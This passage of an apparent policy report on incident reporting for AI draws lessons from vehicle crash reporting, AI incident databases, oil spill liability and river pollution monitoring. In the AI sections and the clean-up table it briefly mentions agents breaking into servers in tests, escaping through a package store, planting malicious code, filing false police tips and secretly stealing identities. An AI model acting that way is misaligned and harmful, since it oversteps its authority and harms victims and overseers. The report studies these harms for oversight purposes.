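The people who run a database can learn more from a count of reports if they know who uses the AI system. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If people over 65 make up 10% of applicants for a benefit and 25% of those who complain that the software wrongly rejected them, they are over-represented among the complaints by a factor of 2.5.

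Reports arrive one at a time. An official who checks for a pattern after each one has many chances to be misled by coincidence, just as someone who tosses a coin for long enough will eventually see ten heads in a row. Ordinary significance tests are designed for a single check. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which stay valid however often the official checks.

One of their tests is easiest to understand as gambling. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the official will tolerate over-representation by a factor of 2, so that up to 20% of reports may come from the group without causing alarm. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new report. If it comes from the group, the gambler's money grows by 40%, and if not, it shrinks by 10%. When the group's true share of reports is 20%, the average result of a bet is

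0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

so the gambler can expect no profit. If the true share is 40%, the money typically grows by about 7% per report and passes $290 after about 80 reports.

The target of $290 is not arbitrary. A gambler who makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290. An official who watches 29 groups, with a separate gambler for each, therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them. (In the actual test, the size of the bet changes as reports come in.)

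This guarantee covers only over-representation among reports. To conclude that a group suffers more harm, the official also has to assume something about how readily its members report. Dai and colleagues make the assumption explicit. If a group is over-represented by at least a factor β, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times the average, then

group's risk of harm ÷ average risk ≥ β ÷ b

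For example, suppose no group reports harm more than 25% more readily than average, so b is 1.25. A group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 then suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. But nobody can find b from the reports alone, and if the group in fact reports 75% more readily than average, its risk may be no higher than anyone else's. Missing a higher risk is at least as worrying, because a group that suffers harm twice as often as average but reports it half as readily will appear in the reports at the average rate.

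The researchers tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They replayed the reports in the order they arrived. With a tolerated factor of 2, the gambling test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Studies published later confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

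This result is impressive, but the replay had the benefit of hindsight because it used only reports that mentioned myocarditis. In March 2021, somebody would have had to choose that condition from everything people were reporting. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors' early case studies could have prompted the choice.

Their other example concerned mortgages. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them from real decisions that three large American lenders made in 2019. They tested 115 combinations of race, sex and age to find groups whose members were often refused loans despite healthy debt-to-income ratios. With a tolerated factor of 1.2, the gambling test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average, and the first group it flagged did face such refusals about 1.7 times as often as average. With a factor of 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports, depending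 on which applicants were most likely to complain.

The method would suit a system like ID.me, the facial identification service that failed to recognise Bill Baine, because the benefits agency knows who applied. It would be harder to use on a chatbot whose maker doesn't know its users' ages or won't share them. The method also requires somebody to collect many complaints about the same system, as *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) recommends. Dai and colleagues exclude databases that catalogue notable accidents at many different companies, because these have no single population of users to compare with.

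### Crash reports without the mileage

The United States already has a mandatory reporting system for one kind of AI. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the Standing General Order that required Cruise to report its San Francisco crash. It requires named companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving in certain conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. A crash is covered only if the system was on during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it.

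NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current thresholds:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report for this alone |
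| Lesser property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the striking | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| A near miss | No report | No report |

Like aviation's list, these thresholds are easy to apply, because it is clear whether an airbag has gone off. A report names the company and vehicle, gives the month and road conditions, and briefly describes the crash.

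Until June 2025, the order required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays to meet this deadline, while the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA therefore extended the deadline to five days. In May 2026 it decided to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

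The 2025 rule changes make yearly counts hard to compare. Carmakers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car was towed, and companies can leave out many minor crashes in which another driver hit a stationary automated car. If the count fell after June 2025, the new rules could explain the entire drop.

Comparing companies is even harder. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that manufacturers differ greatly in how much data their cars transmit. One carmaker may learn of an airbag deployment within minutes, while another may not know until a customer calls. The carmaker with better data will report more crashes and may look more dangerous.

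A company has to report a crash only when it has notice of it, which NHTSA defines broadly enough to include a news story or an unverified complaint. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, gave the agency two examples involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks afterwards, from social media. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, a month afterwards, when federal investigators contacted it. Ford had a programme that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed it to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that has the technology to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify crashes. AI developers that already store their agents' transcripts would have even less excuse for not checking them for incidents.

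Companies also do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one firm reports 50 crashes and its cars drove 10 million miles, while another reports 20 crashes and its cars drove 1 million miles. The first firm had five crashes per million miles and the second had 20, but the first would look less safe in the published data because it reported more crashes.

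Researchers have to get mileage from sources other than the crash reports, and a company that publishes it voluntarily can stop. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes the distance its cars cover, so researchers can divide its reported crashes by that distance and compare the result with human drivers in the same cities. It is fairer to compare only crashes that set off an airbag, because a robotaxi company must report minor scrapes that a human driver would not report to the police. Drivers use assistance systems heavily on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway, so a low crash rate may reflect the type of road more than the software.

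NHTSA can often manage without mileage data because it uses the order mainly as an early warning of defects. It also reads consumer complaints and news reports. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Five similar crashes justify looking for a fault, whether the cars had driven 10 million miles or 100 million.

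Another weakness of the order is that companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the narrative of what happened, the software version, and whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for. An investigator looking for a fault needs these details, and other manufacturers would most want to read them. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road rarely do.

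A reporting law for AI agents could fix the denominator problem by requiring companies to supply usage figures with their reports. Choosing a unit comparable to the mile would be harder. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one per 47,000, but those were cybersecurity tests, which give a model far more opportunity to break into something than a customer's request for a recipe does. Hours of work with internet access might be a better unit than runs or users.

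### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database has no denominator either. It held just over 1,000 reports in 2020 and 4,743 reports, covering 962 incidents, on 10 March 2025. This growth doesn't show how much more harm AI was doing, because AI use and press interest in AI also rose sharply over that period. The count also depends on how much spare time a few people give to it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors.

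News coverage is an unrepresentative sample of harm. Journalists write about a Tesla crash or a helpline chatbot that tells people with eating disorders to diet, and both are in the database. They are less likely to write about the fiftieth case of a familiar harm, so a harm could become more common while its share of the database shrinks. The number of reports attached to a single incident ranges from one to 58 and reflects how much the incident interested the press.

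The articles also rarely explain what went wrong technically. Richards and colleagues accept that the database therefore falls short of its original purpose of preventing repeated mistakes. They describe an exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae, the critic of hospital reporting, could identify 24 sources of risk in that case because official investigators had published detailed reports. Most incidents in the database have no such reports. Its editors have tried to fill the gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began have one.

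Richards and colleagues use the news articles as evidence of how people and institutions react to harm. They sorted all 962 incidents by who built the system, who used it and who suffered, then looked closely at the 48 with formal responses. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response, even though it was clear who was responsible. The strongest demands for new laws seemed to follow incidents whose makers nobody could identify, mostly deepfakes. There were also tentative signs that organisations got fuller responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

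These findings are useful to a legislator deciding whom the existing system fails, but they come from a biased sample, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a company may have apologised privately to a user without any journalist hearing of it.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also draws on the news. Its software can read far more articles than a few editors can, and it isn't affected by fatigue or staff turnover. But it can count new commentary on an old event as a new event, and a change to the software can suddenly change the count. Human editors are better able to notice that two articles describe the same chatbot. Neither method can find a harm that no journalist covered, so agreement between the two databases would be weak evidence that either count was right.

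### What a few reports can reveal

Incomplete reports can still reveal a new kind of failure. If doctors report only 6% of a drug's reactions, and each decides independently, the chance of receiving at least one report is 46% after ten cases and 95% after 50. A few reports may be enough when the reaction is very unusual. For example, suspicion about myocarditis after vaccination began when doctors described small numbers of patients, and the statistical work came later.

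AI has already had similar cases. People decided that 20 unauthorised visa applications deserved attention without needing to know how many forms AI models had filled in. Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. They want reports to uncover risks that existing regulators can deal with. Regulators can do that without an accurate total.

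The reply is much weaker for harms that look ordinary. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a clinical trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Older patients have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor treating a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Similarly, a patient who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may blame the illness, so some AI harms may never be reported.

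For harms like these, the inspector general's method is a better model than the hospitals' own systems. The reviewers could estimate a rate because they chose patients at random instead of waiting for complaints. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen medical conversations with a chatbot and found 20 wrong doses could estimate the error rate at about 0.2%, even if no user had complained. The company would have to protect its users' privacy, and the review wouldn't show how many people took those doses.

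## Oil spills: notification, liability and clean-up

American law on oil spills relies on the fact that almost anyone can notice oil on water, whereas a patient may never notice a wrong dose. The law also goes further than aviation's reporting systems, because the company that reports a spill must then stop it, clean it up and pay the people it hurt. Oil spills are therefore the clearest precedent for linking the duty to report harm with the duty to remedy it.

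### What follows a sheen

Under EPA's *Discharge of Oil* (2025), a spill must be reported if it leaves a film, sheen or discoloration on the water or the shore, which a cupful of oil can do. If a hose slips while a barge is taking on fuel in the Mississippi and a film spreads over the water, the person in charge doesn't have to estimate the damage before deciding whether to report it. The rule also forbids adding anything to the oil to avoid reporting a spill, so the crew can't disperse the film with detergent instead.

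The report goes by telephone to the National Response Center, which the Coast Guard runs. The Clean Water Act, in the U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability*, requires the person in charge to call as soon as they know about the spill, and federal officials must immediately warn any state the oil may reach. Failing to call can lead to up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can't use the call against that person in a criminal case unless the person lied in it. This protection covers individuals but not companies, so a captain has a good reason to call even if the owner would rather wait.

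The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the owner or operator, careless or not, pay for the clean-up and for other people's losses. The only complete defences are narrow ones, such as an act of war or an exceptional natural disaster. The Act also caps liability. Under the limits in the U.S. Code, which regulators raise for inflation, the owner of a double-hulled tanker of 100,000 gross tons owes at most $190 million. The cap does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent, broke a federal safety rule, failed to report the spill or refused to help with the clean-up. An owner who fails to report also loses the complete defences.

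A big spill can cost billions of dollars, so an owner who hides one risks far more than the $1 million maximum penalty in California's AI law, and the risk grows with the damage. Innes's model assumed that a firm that reports will also clean up, whereas the oil law requires a company to do both to keep its liability cap.

Victims can claim compensation from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund if the owner is bankrupt or has reached the liability cap, or if nobody can tell whose oil it is. Congress financed the fund mainly through a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil. The fund can also pay for an urgent clean-up and recover the money from the responsible company later.

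The owners of tankers and large oil facilities must plan for the worst case, which for a ship means losing its whole cargo in bad weather. The plan must name someone with the authority to start the clean-up, and it must show that crews and equipment will be available, usually under contract.

### The Torrey Canyon and the Exxon Valdez

Very little of today's system for notification, liability and clean-up existed in March 1967, when the tanker Torrey Canyon hit a reef off Cornwall and lost 119,000 tonnes of oil. Britain had no plan for such a spill. The air force bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and crews sprayed the beaches with detergents that did more harm to shore life than the oil did. The owner asked an American court to limit its liability to $50, the value of the one surviving lifeboat. Britain and France eventually settled for a total of £3 million.

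Two international conventions followed. The first, in 1969, made the shipowner liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and required insurance. It also settled in advance whom to sue, since victims would otherwise have faced a captain, a charterer and an owner blaming one another. The second, in 1971, created a fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, to cover losses above the owner's limit. The United States drew up its first national response plan in 1968. It never ratified the conventions, partly because its coastal states wanted to keep their own stricter laws.

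On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled 37,000 tonnes of oil. The captain promptly radioed the Coast Guard that the ship was aground and leaking, so notification worked, but the clean-up failed. The documentary-maker Retro Report recounts that the industry had promised recovery equipment within six hours, and that a marine toxicologist who flew over the wreck after nine hours saw none. The pipeline company responsible for the first response had disbanded its emergency team eight years before, and its response vessels were under snow or under repair. Then a storm spread the oil, and crews recovered less than 15% of it.

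Exxon spent more than $2 billion cleaning up the Exxon Valdez spill and paid $300 million to people it had harmed. A jury awarded another $5 billion in punitive damages, but Exxon appealed for 14 years, and in 2008 the Supreme Court cut the award to about a tenth of that amount. By 2006, about 4,000 of the original plaintiffs had died. Their right to compensation did them little good because they died before the case ended, which is a strong argument for a fund that pays victims first and then seeks to recover the money from the company.

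Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill. The act required tug escorts in the waters where the Exxon Valdez had run aground, and double hulls, so that a ship could tear its outer hull without losing its cargo. It also raised owners' liability, required more realistic response plans and brought the trust fund into operation.

### Fewer spills, several causes

ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) counts the world's accidental tanker spills of seven tonnes or more. ITOPF is a non-profit that advises on spills, and shipowners fund it through their insurers.

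| Period | Spills a year | Of which over 700 tonnes | Oil lost in the whole period (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 78.8 | 24.5 | 3,195,000 |
| 1980s | 45.4 | 9.4 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 35.8 | 7.7 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 18.1 | 3.2 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 6.3 | 1.8 | 164,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 42,000 |

Large spills have become far less common, and because the oil trade grew over the same period, the number per tonne shipped fell even further. But large spills had already dropped by more than 60% between the 1970s and the 1980s, before the 1990 Act, and the decline was slowest in the 1990s, just after it.

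That doesn't show whether the Act was useful. Owners replaced single-hulled ships over about two decades, so if double hulls reduced spills, the benefit would have come late, as it did. The Act also had effects outside America, because it kept single-hulled tankers out of a very large market and other countries soon adopted similar rules.

Groundings caused 30% of spills in the 1970s but only 8% of those since 2010. Satellite navigation helps ships avoid groundings, and a double hull helps keep the oil in when a ship runs aground, so either could explain the drop. Hull failures also caused a much smaller share of spills after the 1990s, which points to better inspection and the scrapping of old ships, though double hulls may also have helped. Liability presumably gave owners a reason to pay for these measures. Reporting a spill can't prevent that spill, and ITOPF's figures don't isolate the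 effect of reporting on later ones.

The figures also leave out spills of less than seven tonnes because information about them is too patchy, although these make up over 80% of the spills ITOPF has recorded. The figures therefore show an improvement only for larger spills, which are the hardest to hide.

### The Taylor Energy leak

In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan set off an underwater mudslide that toppled a Taylor Energy oil platform about 10 miles off Louisiana. The slide buried the pipes from 28 wells, and oil began to rise from the seabed. The National Response Center received reports of the leak for years, but there were problems with the amounts of oil they described.

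| Date | Source of the estimate | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | Interior Department, from sightings of slicks | 22 |
| March 2013 | Federal officials, from flights by Taylor's contractor | about 12 |
| Before the 2018 survey | Taylor Energy | 3 to 5 |
| September 2018 | Government scientists, from sonar and samples taken under water | 378 to 4,536 |
| From spring 2019 | Oil collected by the Coast Guard's containment system | about 1,260 |

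Officials based the 2013 figure on reports from the company's own contractor, according to Fox Business' *Evolving estimates indicate Taylor Energy's 11 year Gulf oil leak worse*, so it was not an independent check. The 2018 survey came from NOAA, the federal ocean and atmosphere agency. NOAA's *An Integrated Assessment of Oil and Gas Release into the Marine Environment* found that most of the oil was coming from several active wells rather than from sediment contaminated in the original accident. NOAA's *NCCOS Scientists Publish Flow Rates for 14-year-long Oil Spill* compares the agency's result with the company's figure of three to five gallons.

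NOAA's range is wide, but the containment system collected about 250 times as much oil each day as Taylor's highest estimate, which leaves little doubt that the estimate was too low. By July 2022 the system had collected over a million gallons, according to NOAA's *Private public effort contains 1 million gallons of oil*. At five gallons a day, that much oil would have taken about 550 years to leak.

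A report from June 2012 shows how an estimate can come out so low. It put 16.59 gallons of oil in a slick 800 feet wide and 3.9 miles long. Spread evenly over that area, that much oil makes a film about 0.04 micrometres thick, roughly the thinnest that people can see. A film one micrometre thick would have contained about 400 gallons. The reported length was doubtful too, because *Same old song and dance* (2012), by SkyTruth, a non-profit that tracks pollution by satellite, measured the slick at about 22 miles.

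SkyTruth had found the leak by luck in 2010, when satellites were photographing that part of the Gulf every day because of the much larger BP spill nearby and the group's founder, John Amos, noticed a separate slick. Gaskill's *Oil spills underreported in Mexican Gulf* quotes Amos as saying that companies "report small because you know that will keep everybody behind their desks". The Coast Guard telephones about every report but sends people to only some. The chemist Ed Overton gives a more innocent explanation for low reports, that a sheen can cover a wide area without containing much oil and nobody can easily measure its thickness.

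Taylor also fought the clean-up. It sued over the Coast Guard's decision to install the containment system and claimed $353 million from the trust fund for its own costs, but the Coast Guard refused the claim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taylor Energy Company to Pay Over $43 Million* explains that, in the settlement, the company gave up its lawsuits, handed over $432 million from a trust for plugging the wells, and paid about $43 million more, which was all it had left. Without the money already in the well-plugging trust, the public would have had to pay for most of the remaining work.

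Officials eventually contained the oil, 15 years after the platform fell, because the law let them do the work themselves and bill the company. The law had worked badly until then because officials relied on the company's figures to judge whether containment was urgent.

### Checking reports from space

Companies often understate the size of their oil spills, and Taylor was an extreme case. Oceanographers at Florida State University compared satellite radar images of the Gulf with reports to the National Response Center. Scientific American's *Minor Oil Spills Are Often Bigger Than Reported* describes their finding that companies consistently reported their slicks, but that the slicks were typically about 13 times larger than stated. An oil industry group objected that kelp and other natural features can look like oil on radar. However, the researchers had checked some slicks from aircraft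 and boats, and false alarms would not easily explain why slicks that companies had reported looked so much larger on radar.

Ian MacDonald, who led the work, said companies could get into legal trouble for not reporting a spill but apparently not for getting its size wrong. Companies accordingly reported spills but did not report their sizes accurately. Even so, Wellock's *Scientists Find Over 90% of Chronic Oil Slicks Come from Human Sources* reports that the Gulf has relatively few slicks by world standards, which researchers partly credit to regulation and enforcement there.

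Ships on the open sea mostly don't report the oil they discharge. Pulitzer Center's *Only 0.5% of 90,000 Oil Slicks Reported* (2025) compares 90,411 slicks that scientists traced to ships in satellite images from 2014 to 2019 with the 474 pollution incidents on record. The comparison is rough, since one discharge might leave several slicks, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Many of the slicks formed when crews deliberately pumped out oily water from the bottom of the ship, because treating it takes time and unloading it in port costs money.

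A ship can sail away from its slick, but a platform stays put. This probably explains much of the difference, and it fits the economists' model, in which firms report what others are likely to trace to them. AI agents can also be easy or hard to trace. Epoch AI could identify whose agents had probed its website, but Transluce's volunteers often could not tell who was running the agents they saw. For oil, chemical analysis can sometimes identify the source. When oil washed up on Grand Isle, Louisiana, in 2011, a laboratory matched it to a well whose owner had reported spilling less than five gallons. The more reliable attribution of agents that GovAI calls for would serve the same purpose.

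Someone also has to follow up on what better detection finds. European satellites send governments alerts about possible spills, but auditors found that governments check fewer than half of them and confirm pollution in only 7% of cases. Some alerts are false, and some slicks have dispersed by the time anyone arrives.

For AI, the closest equivalent to the size of an oil slick is the extent of a break-in: how many systems the agent entered, for how long, and what it took. A developer has the same reason as an oil company to report a low estimate, and may also not know the true extent. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four when it found more transcripts. A reporting law could require developers to explain how they reached their figures and correct them later. Eric Schaeffer, a former enforcement chief at the EPA, complained in 2011 that spill reports lacked both explanations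 and corrections.

### What clean-up would mean for AI

An order to remedy the harm, like the one the White House gave in October, has a clear meaning when there is oil on a beach, but for AI it covers several quite different jobs.

| Harm | Possible clean-up | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a company's servers | Stop the agent, change stolen passwords, remove anything it installed, tell the owner what it touched | Data it copied elsewhere |
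| An agent sends the police a false tip | Retract it and correct every record that used it | The effects on anyone the police questioned |
| An agent slips malicious code into shared software | Remove the code, publish a clean version, warn users | Copies that nobody updates |
| A chatbot gives wrong doses | Repair or withdraw it, find and warn patients, compensate them | Injuries |
| A company leaks personal data | Delete its copies, ask websites to remove theirs, pay for fraud losses | Copies that strangers keep |
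| Someone publishes or steals a model's weights | Ask websites to remove them, strengthen likely targets | Every copy already made |

Withdrawing a model is in some ways easier than stopping a leak from an oil well. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off in minutes, though the sudden loss may harm a hospital that depends on it. Repairing the model is less certain, because further training may stop it giving one kind of wrong dose without fixing the underlying weakness. Somebody therefore has to test the repaired version on cases the developer didn't use.

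Deleting private data can also mean deleting a model trained on it, because the model may reproduce some of the data after the original files are gone. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. But a model should be kept until any investigators have finished with it.

Published model weights are the hardest case for clean-up. Unlike oil, copied files don't eventually break down, and anyone with suitable computers can run them. The model may become less dangerous as software owners fix the flaws it could exploit, but the developer doesn't control that. A duty to clean up can't do much, so the effort has to go into deciding whether to publish and into guarding weights that the developer means to keep private.

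Oil law is a useful model for dealing with damage that nobody can undo. Besides the cost of removal, the responsible company pays for harm to wildlife and habitats, and officials use the money to restore them or acquire equivalents elsewhere. Taylor paid $16.5 million for this harm. By analogy, a developer whose weights had leaked could pay to find and fix flaws in widely used software. This would not recover the weights, but it would leave fewer flaws that someone could use them to exploit.

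An AI developer could also arrange the clean-up before an accident, as spill plans do for oil. It could plan for its largest foreseeable escape, such as a thousand agents with stolen passwords on a holiday weekend. The plan would name who may shut the agents down and who calls the victims. Alaska's experience suggests holding unannounced drills, because most of the equipment promised there was not actually available.

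GovAI proposes repair plans and follow-up checks. Governments could also borrow from oil law the power to step in when a company stalls, which the Coast Guard needed with Taylor. They could use it to warn victims or clean an infected server, but they could hardly retrain a developer's model. To get a model repaired, they would need a different threat, such as forbidding the developer to run the model until the repair passes its tests.

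### Who should pay

Pollution law offers two kinds of fund, and they would work very differently for AI. Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, starts from Vermont's climate law, which set out to make companies pay a share of what climate change has cost the state if they were responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about two decades. Frazier suggests doing the same for AI. If cyberattacks rose over five years and a meaningful fraction resulted from advances in AI, the developers would pay part of the public cost of recovery. Large companies that replaced workers quickly might also pay towards the cost of unemployment.

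One objection to holding developers liable is that the fault lies with whoever misused the model. Frazier answers that carmakers pay for defective cars, though not for drivers' mistakes, and that a developer that can't make its model resistant to serious misuse shouldn't release it. This is persuasive for a model that breaks into a server unprompted, but much less so for one that helps a criminal write a convincing email, since a word processor also helps with that.

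In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) offers a more precise rule, from a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The victims could recover damages from the developer if the conduct would be unlawful for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Like the 1969 convention, the rule settles who pays when several parties could each blame the others.

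Weil prefers such strict liability to the usual test of reasonable care, because courts apply that test narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. They would probably ask an AI company whether it had followed established safety practices, even if the best of those practices were plainly inadequate.

Deciding each developer's share would be harder. Frazier thinks it may be manageable because a handful of companies make the most popular models, but a model's popularity is a poor guide to how much harm it causes. A company with 100 million users who mostly ask for recipes may contribute less to cyberattacks than a small company whose model has no safeguards. Vermont can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide, which do the same damage whoever emits them, but nobody has an equivalent unit for AI.

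The third difficulty is retroactivity. Vermont's law charges companies for conduct that was legal at the time, and Frazier expects years of litigation over whether this is constitutional. The older federal Superfund law, which has paid for cleaning up toxic waste sites since 1980, also covers dumping that was legal when it happened, and American courts have upheld it. But an old waste site has a location and often records of who used it, which a general rise in cyberattacks does not.

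The oil spill fund avoids most of these problems because it collects a small charge in advance and pays for particular events. A similar fund for AI could raise $100 million a year from a 0.1% levy on $100 billion of sales. If an unidentified AI agent wiped a clinic's records, the clinic could claim from the fund within weeks, without first proving whose agent it was. The fund could then pursue the developer if investigators found one. Careful companies would still subsidise careless ones, and developers that give their models away would pay nothing under a levy on sales. A fund that paid claims too readily would also attract fraud, since almost any computer failure could look like an agent's work. The fund would not help people whose jobs AI gradually displaced, but it could start much sooner than a scheme that had to divide up the blame for unemployment.

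### Waiting for AI's Exxon Valdez

California, New York and the European Union passed AI laws without a disaster comparable to the Exxon Valdez spill, and the White House demanded reports in October 2026 after events that injured nobody. The frequent prediction that AI will get serious regulation only after such a disaster is therefore already wrong if taken literally. But those laws set high thresholds and the White House created no legal duty, so it may still be true that strict rules will come only after a catastrophe.

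The history of oil spills suggests that waiting for a disaster to prompt a law is risky. The Exxon Valdez ranks only 36th by size in ITOPF's list of spills. The Atlantic Empress lost nearly eight times as much oil off Tobago in 1979 and is largely forgotten. The Exxon Valdez drew more attention because its oil reached an American shoreline, television showed blackened beaches every night, and the ship belonged to a famous company. An AI disaster that hurt people slowly, or in a poor country, might not lead to any law.

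Congress had argued over a broad oil liability law for more than a decade before 1989. The spill ended the deadlock, and Congress could act within 17 months partly because much of the drafting was already done. In 1973, when Congress approved the Alaskan pipeline, the government initially supported double-hulled tankers, but the promise was not kept. Alaska passed its own safety law, the oil industry sued, arguing that it intruded on federal authority, and a court struck it down. John Havelock, a former Alaska attorney general, told Retro Report that it had been a mistake not to get the assurances in writing. AI companies' voluntary promises to report incidents have the same weakness.

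Public attention then moved on. By 2010 the government had spent less than half of the money it had authorised for clean-up research, and oil companies had invested very little in new equipment. That April BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a spill 12 times the size of the Exxon Valdez's. Crews responded with much the same booms and skimmers that they had used in 1989.

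The 1990 Act's tanker rules, such as those on double hulls and tug escorts, did not help on a drilling rig, but its general rules applied from the first day and required BP to report the oil, remove it and pay. After an AI disaster, legislators will be under pressure to ban whatever caused it. If agents had escaped through a shared package store, as OpenAI's did, a law about package stores would be out of date within a year or two. A duty to report any unauthorised break-in and repair the damage would still apply to whatever agents did next.

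## Rivers: self-monitoring and warning those downstream

Oil law treats every spill as a failure, but most of the pollution that reaches a river from a factory pipe is legal, because the authorities allow the factory to release a certain amount every day. No single event triggers a report, so someone has to keep measuring. In the United States and England, the polluter usually does this. AI developers similarly test their own models and keep the logs.

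Rivers also carry pollution to people who had no part in causing it and may not know it is coming. The countries along the Rhine have a system for warning people downstream, but there is no equivalent for AI.

### Permits and monthly reports

The Clean Water Act of 1972 forbids anyone to discharge pollutants from a pipe or ditch into American waters without a permit. A slaughterhouse's permit, for example, lists each pollutant and typically sets one limit for the monthly average and another for any single day. Regulators base the limits on what good treatment equipment can achieve and tighten them if the river would still be too polluted. The company takes samples on a fixed schedule and sends the results to the regulator, usually every month. If it breaks a limit in a way that may endanger health or the environment, it must tell the regulator within 24 hours and send a written report within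 five days.

Self-monitoring of river pollution works very differently from confidential reporting in aviation. The monthly reports are public, and a company that reports breaking a limit has more or less proved the case against itself, because it is liable even if it wasn't careless.

Companies still have a reason to report honestly. A company that breaks a limit usually pays a civil fine, but knowingly falsifying a report is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A named official has to sign each report, so a manager who changed a figure would risk prison to save the company money.

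Anyone affected by the pollution can also enforce the permits by suing after 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Any penalty goes to the Treasury, but the court can make the polluter pay the legal costs of those who sue and win. In the 1980s the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, an environmental group, sued a meatpacker on Virginia's Pagan River using the company's own monitoring reports. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that citizens can't sue over violations that are entirely in the past, but the foundation eventually won a penalty of about $290,000.

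Ten years later, a court fined the meatpacker's parent company, Smithfield Foods, $12.6 million for further pollution of the same river. A man who had run its treatment works went to prison for falsifying reports. In the first case, the foundation could use the self-monitoring reports as evidence only because the meatpacker had reported honestly.

Enforcement seems to matter a great deal. The economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that after a regulator fined one pulp or paper mill, violations at mills across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. They used the mills' own figures, so some of the fall could reflect false reporting, but a fine for pollution is an unlikely reason for a mill to start falsifying its reports and risking prison.

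### The Cuyahoga fire

People usually trace the Clean Water Act to June 1969, when the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland was so dirty that it caught fire. In this account, the fire horrified the country, and Congress stepped in where the city and state had done nothing.

The legal scholar Jonathan Adler corrected most of this in *Fables of the Cuyahoga* (2002). The 1969 fire lasted about half an hour and did roughly $50,000 of damage, mostly to two railway bridges. Local newspapers gave it little space. The river had burned many times since the 1860s. A fire in 1912 killed five people, and one in 1952 did more than $1 million of damage. Time magazine made the 1969 fire famous, but the photograph it printed was of the 1952 fire.

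Cleveland's voters had also approved $100 million of borrowing in 1968 to clean up the river. Adler argues that Ohio's permits had hindered the cleanup by protecting industrial polluters from stricter action by the city.

The fire did help build support for a federal law, even if people misremembered it. But river fires were a poor measure of the river's health. They had become rarer because people were keeping more oil and debris out of the water, and there had been no major one for 17 years. A count of fires would have made the Cuyahoga look as if it was recovering, and people had to test the water to find out that hardly anything could live in its lower reaches.

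Adler's point about state permits is also a warning for AI. A permit sets out what a company may do as well as what it may not, and a weak permit can protect the company from people who want stricter rules.

### Sewage in England

England privatised its water companies in 1989. At first, the regulator took its own samples from sewage works, but from about 2010 the companies took most of them under a system called operator self-monitoring. This saved public money and made polluters pay for the testing. Over the next decade the government cut the Environment Agency's budget for environmental protection by more than half, leaving it less money to check the companies' work.

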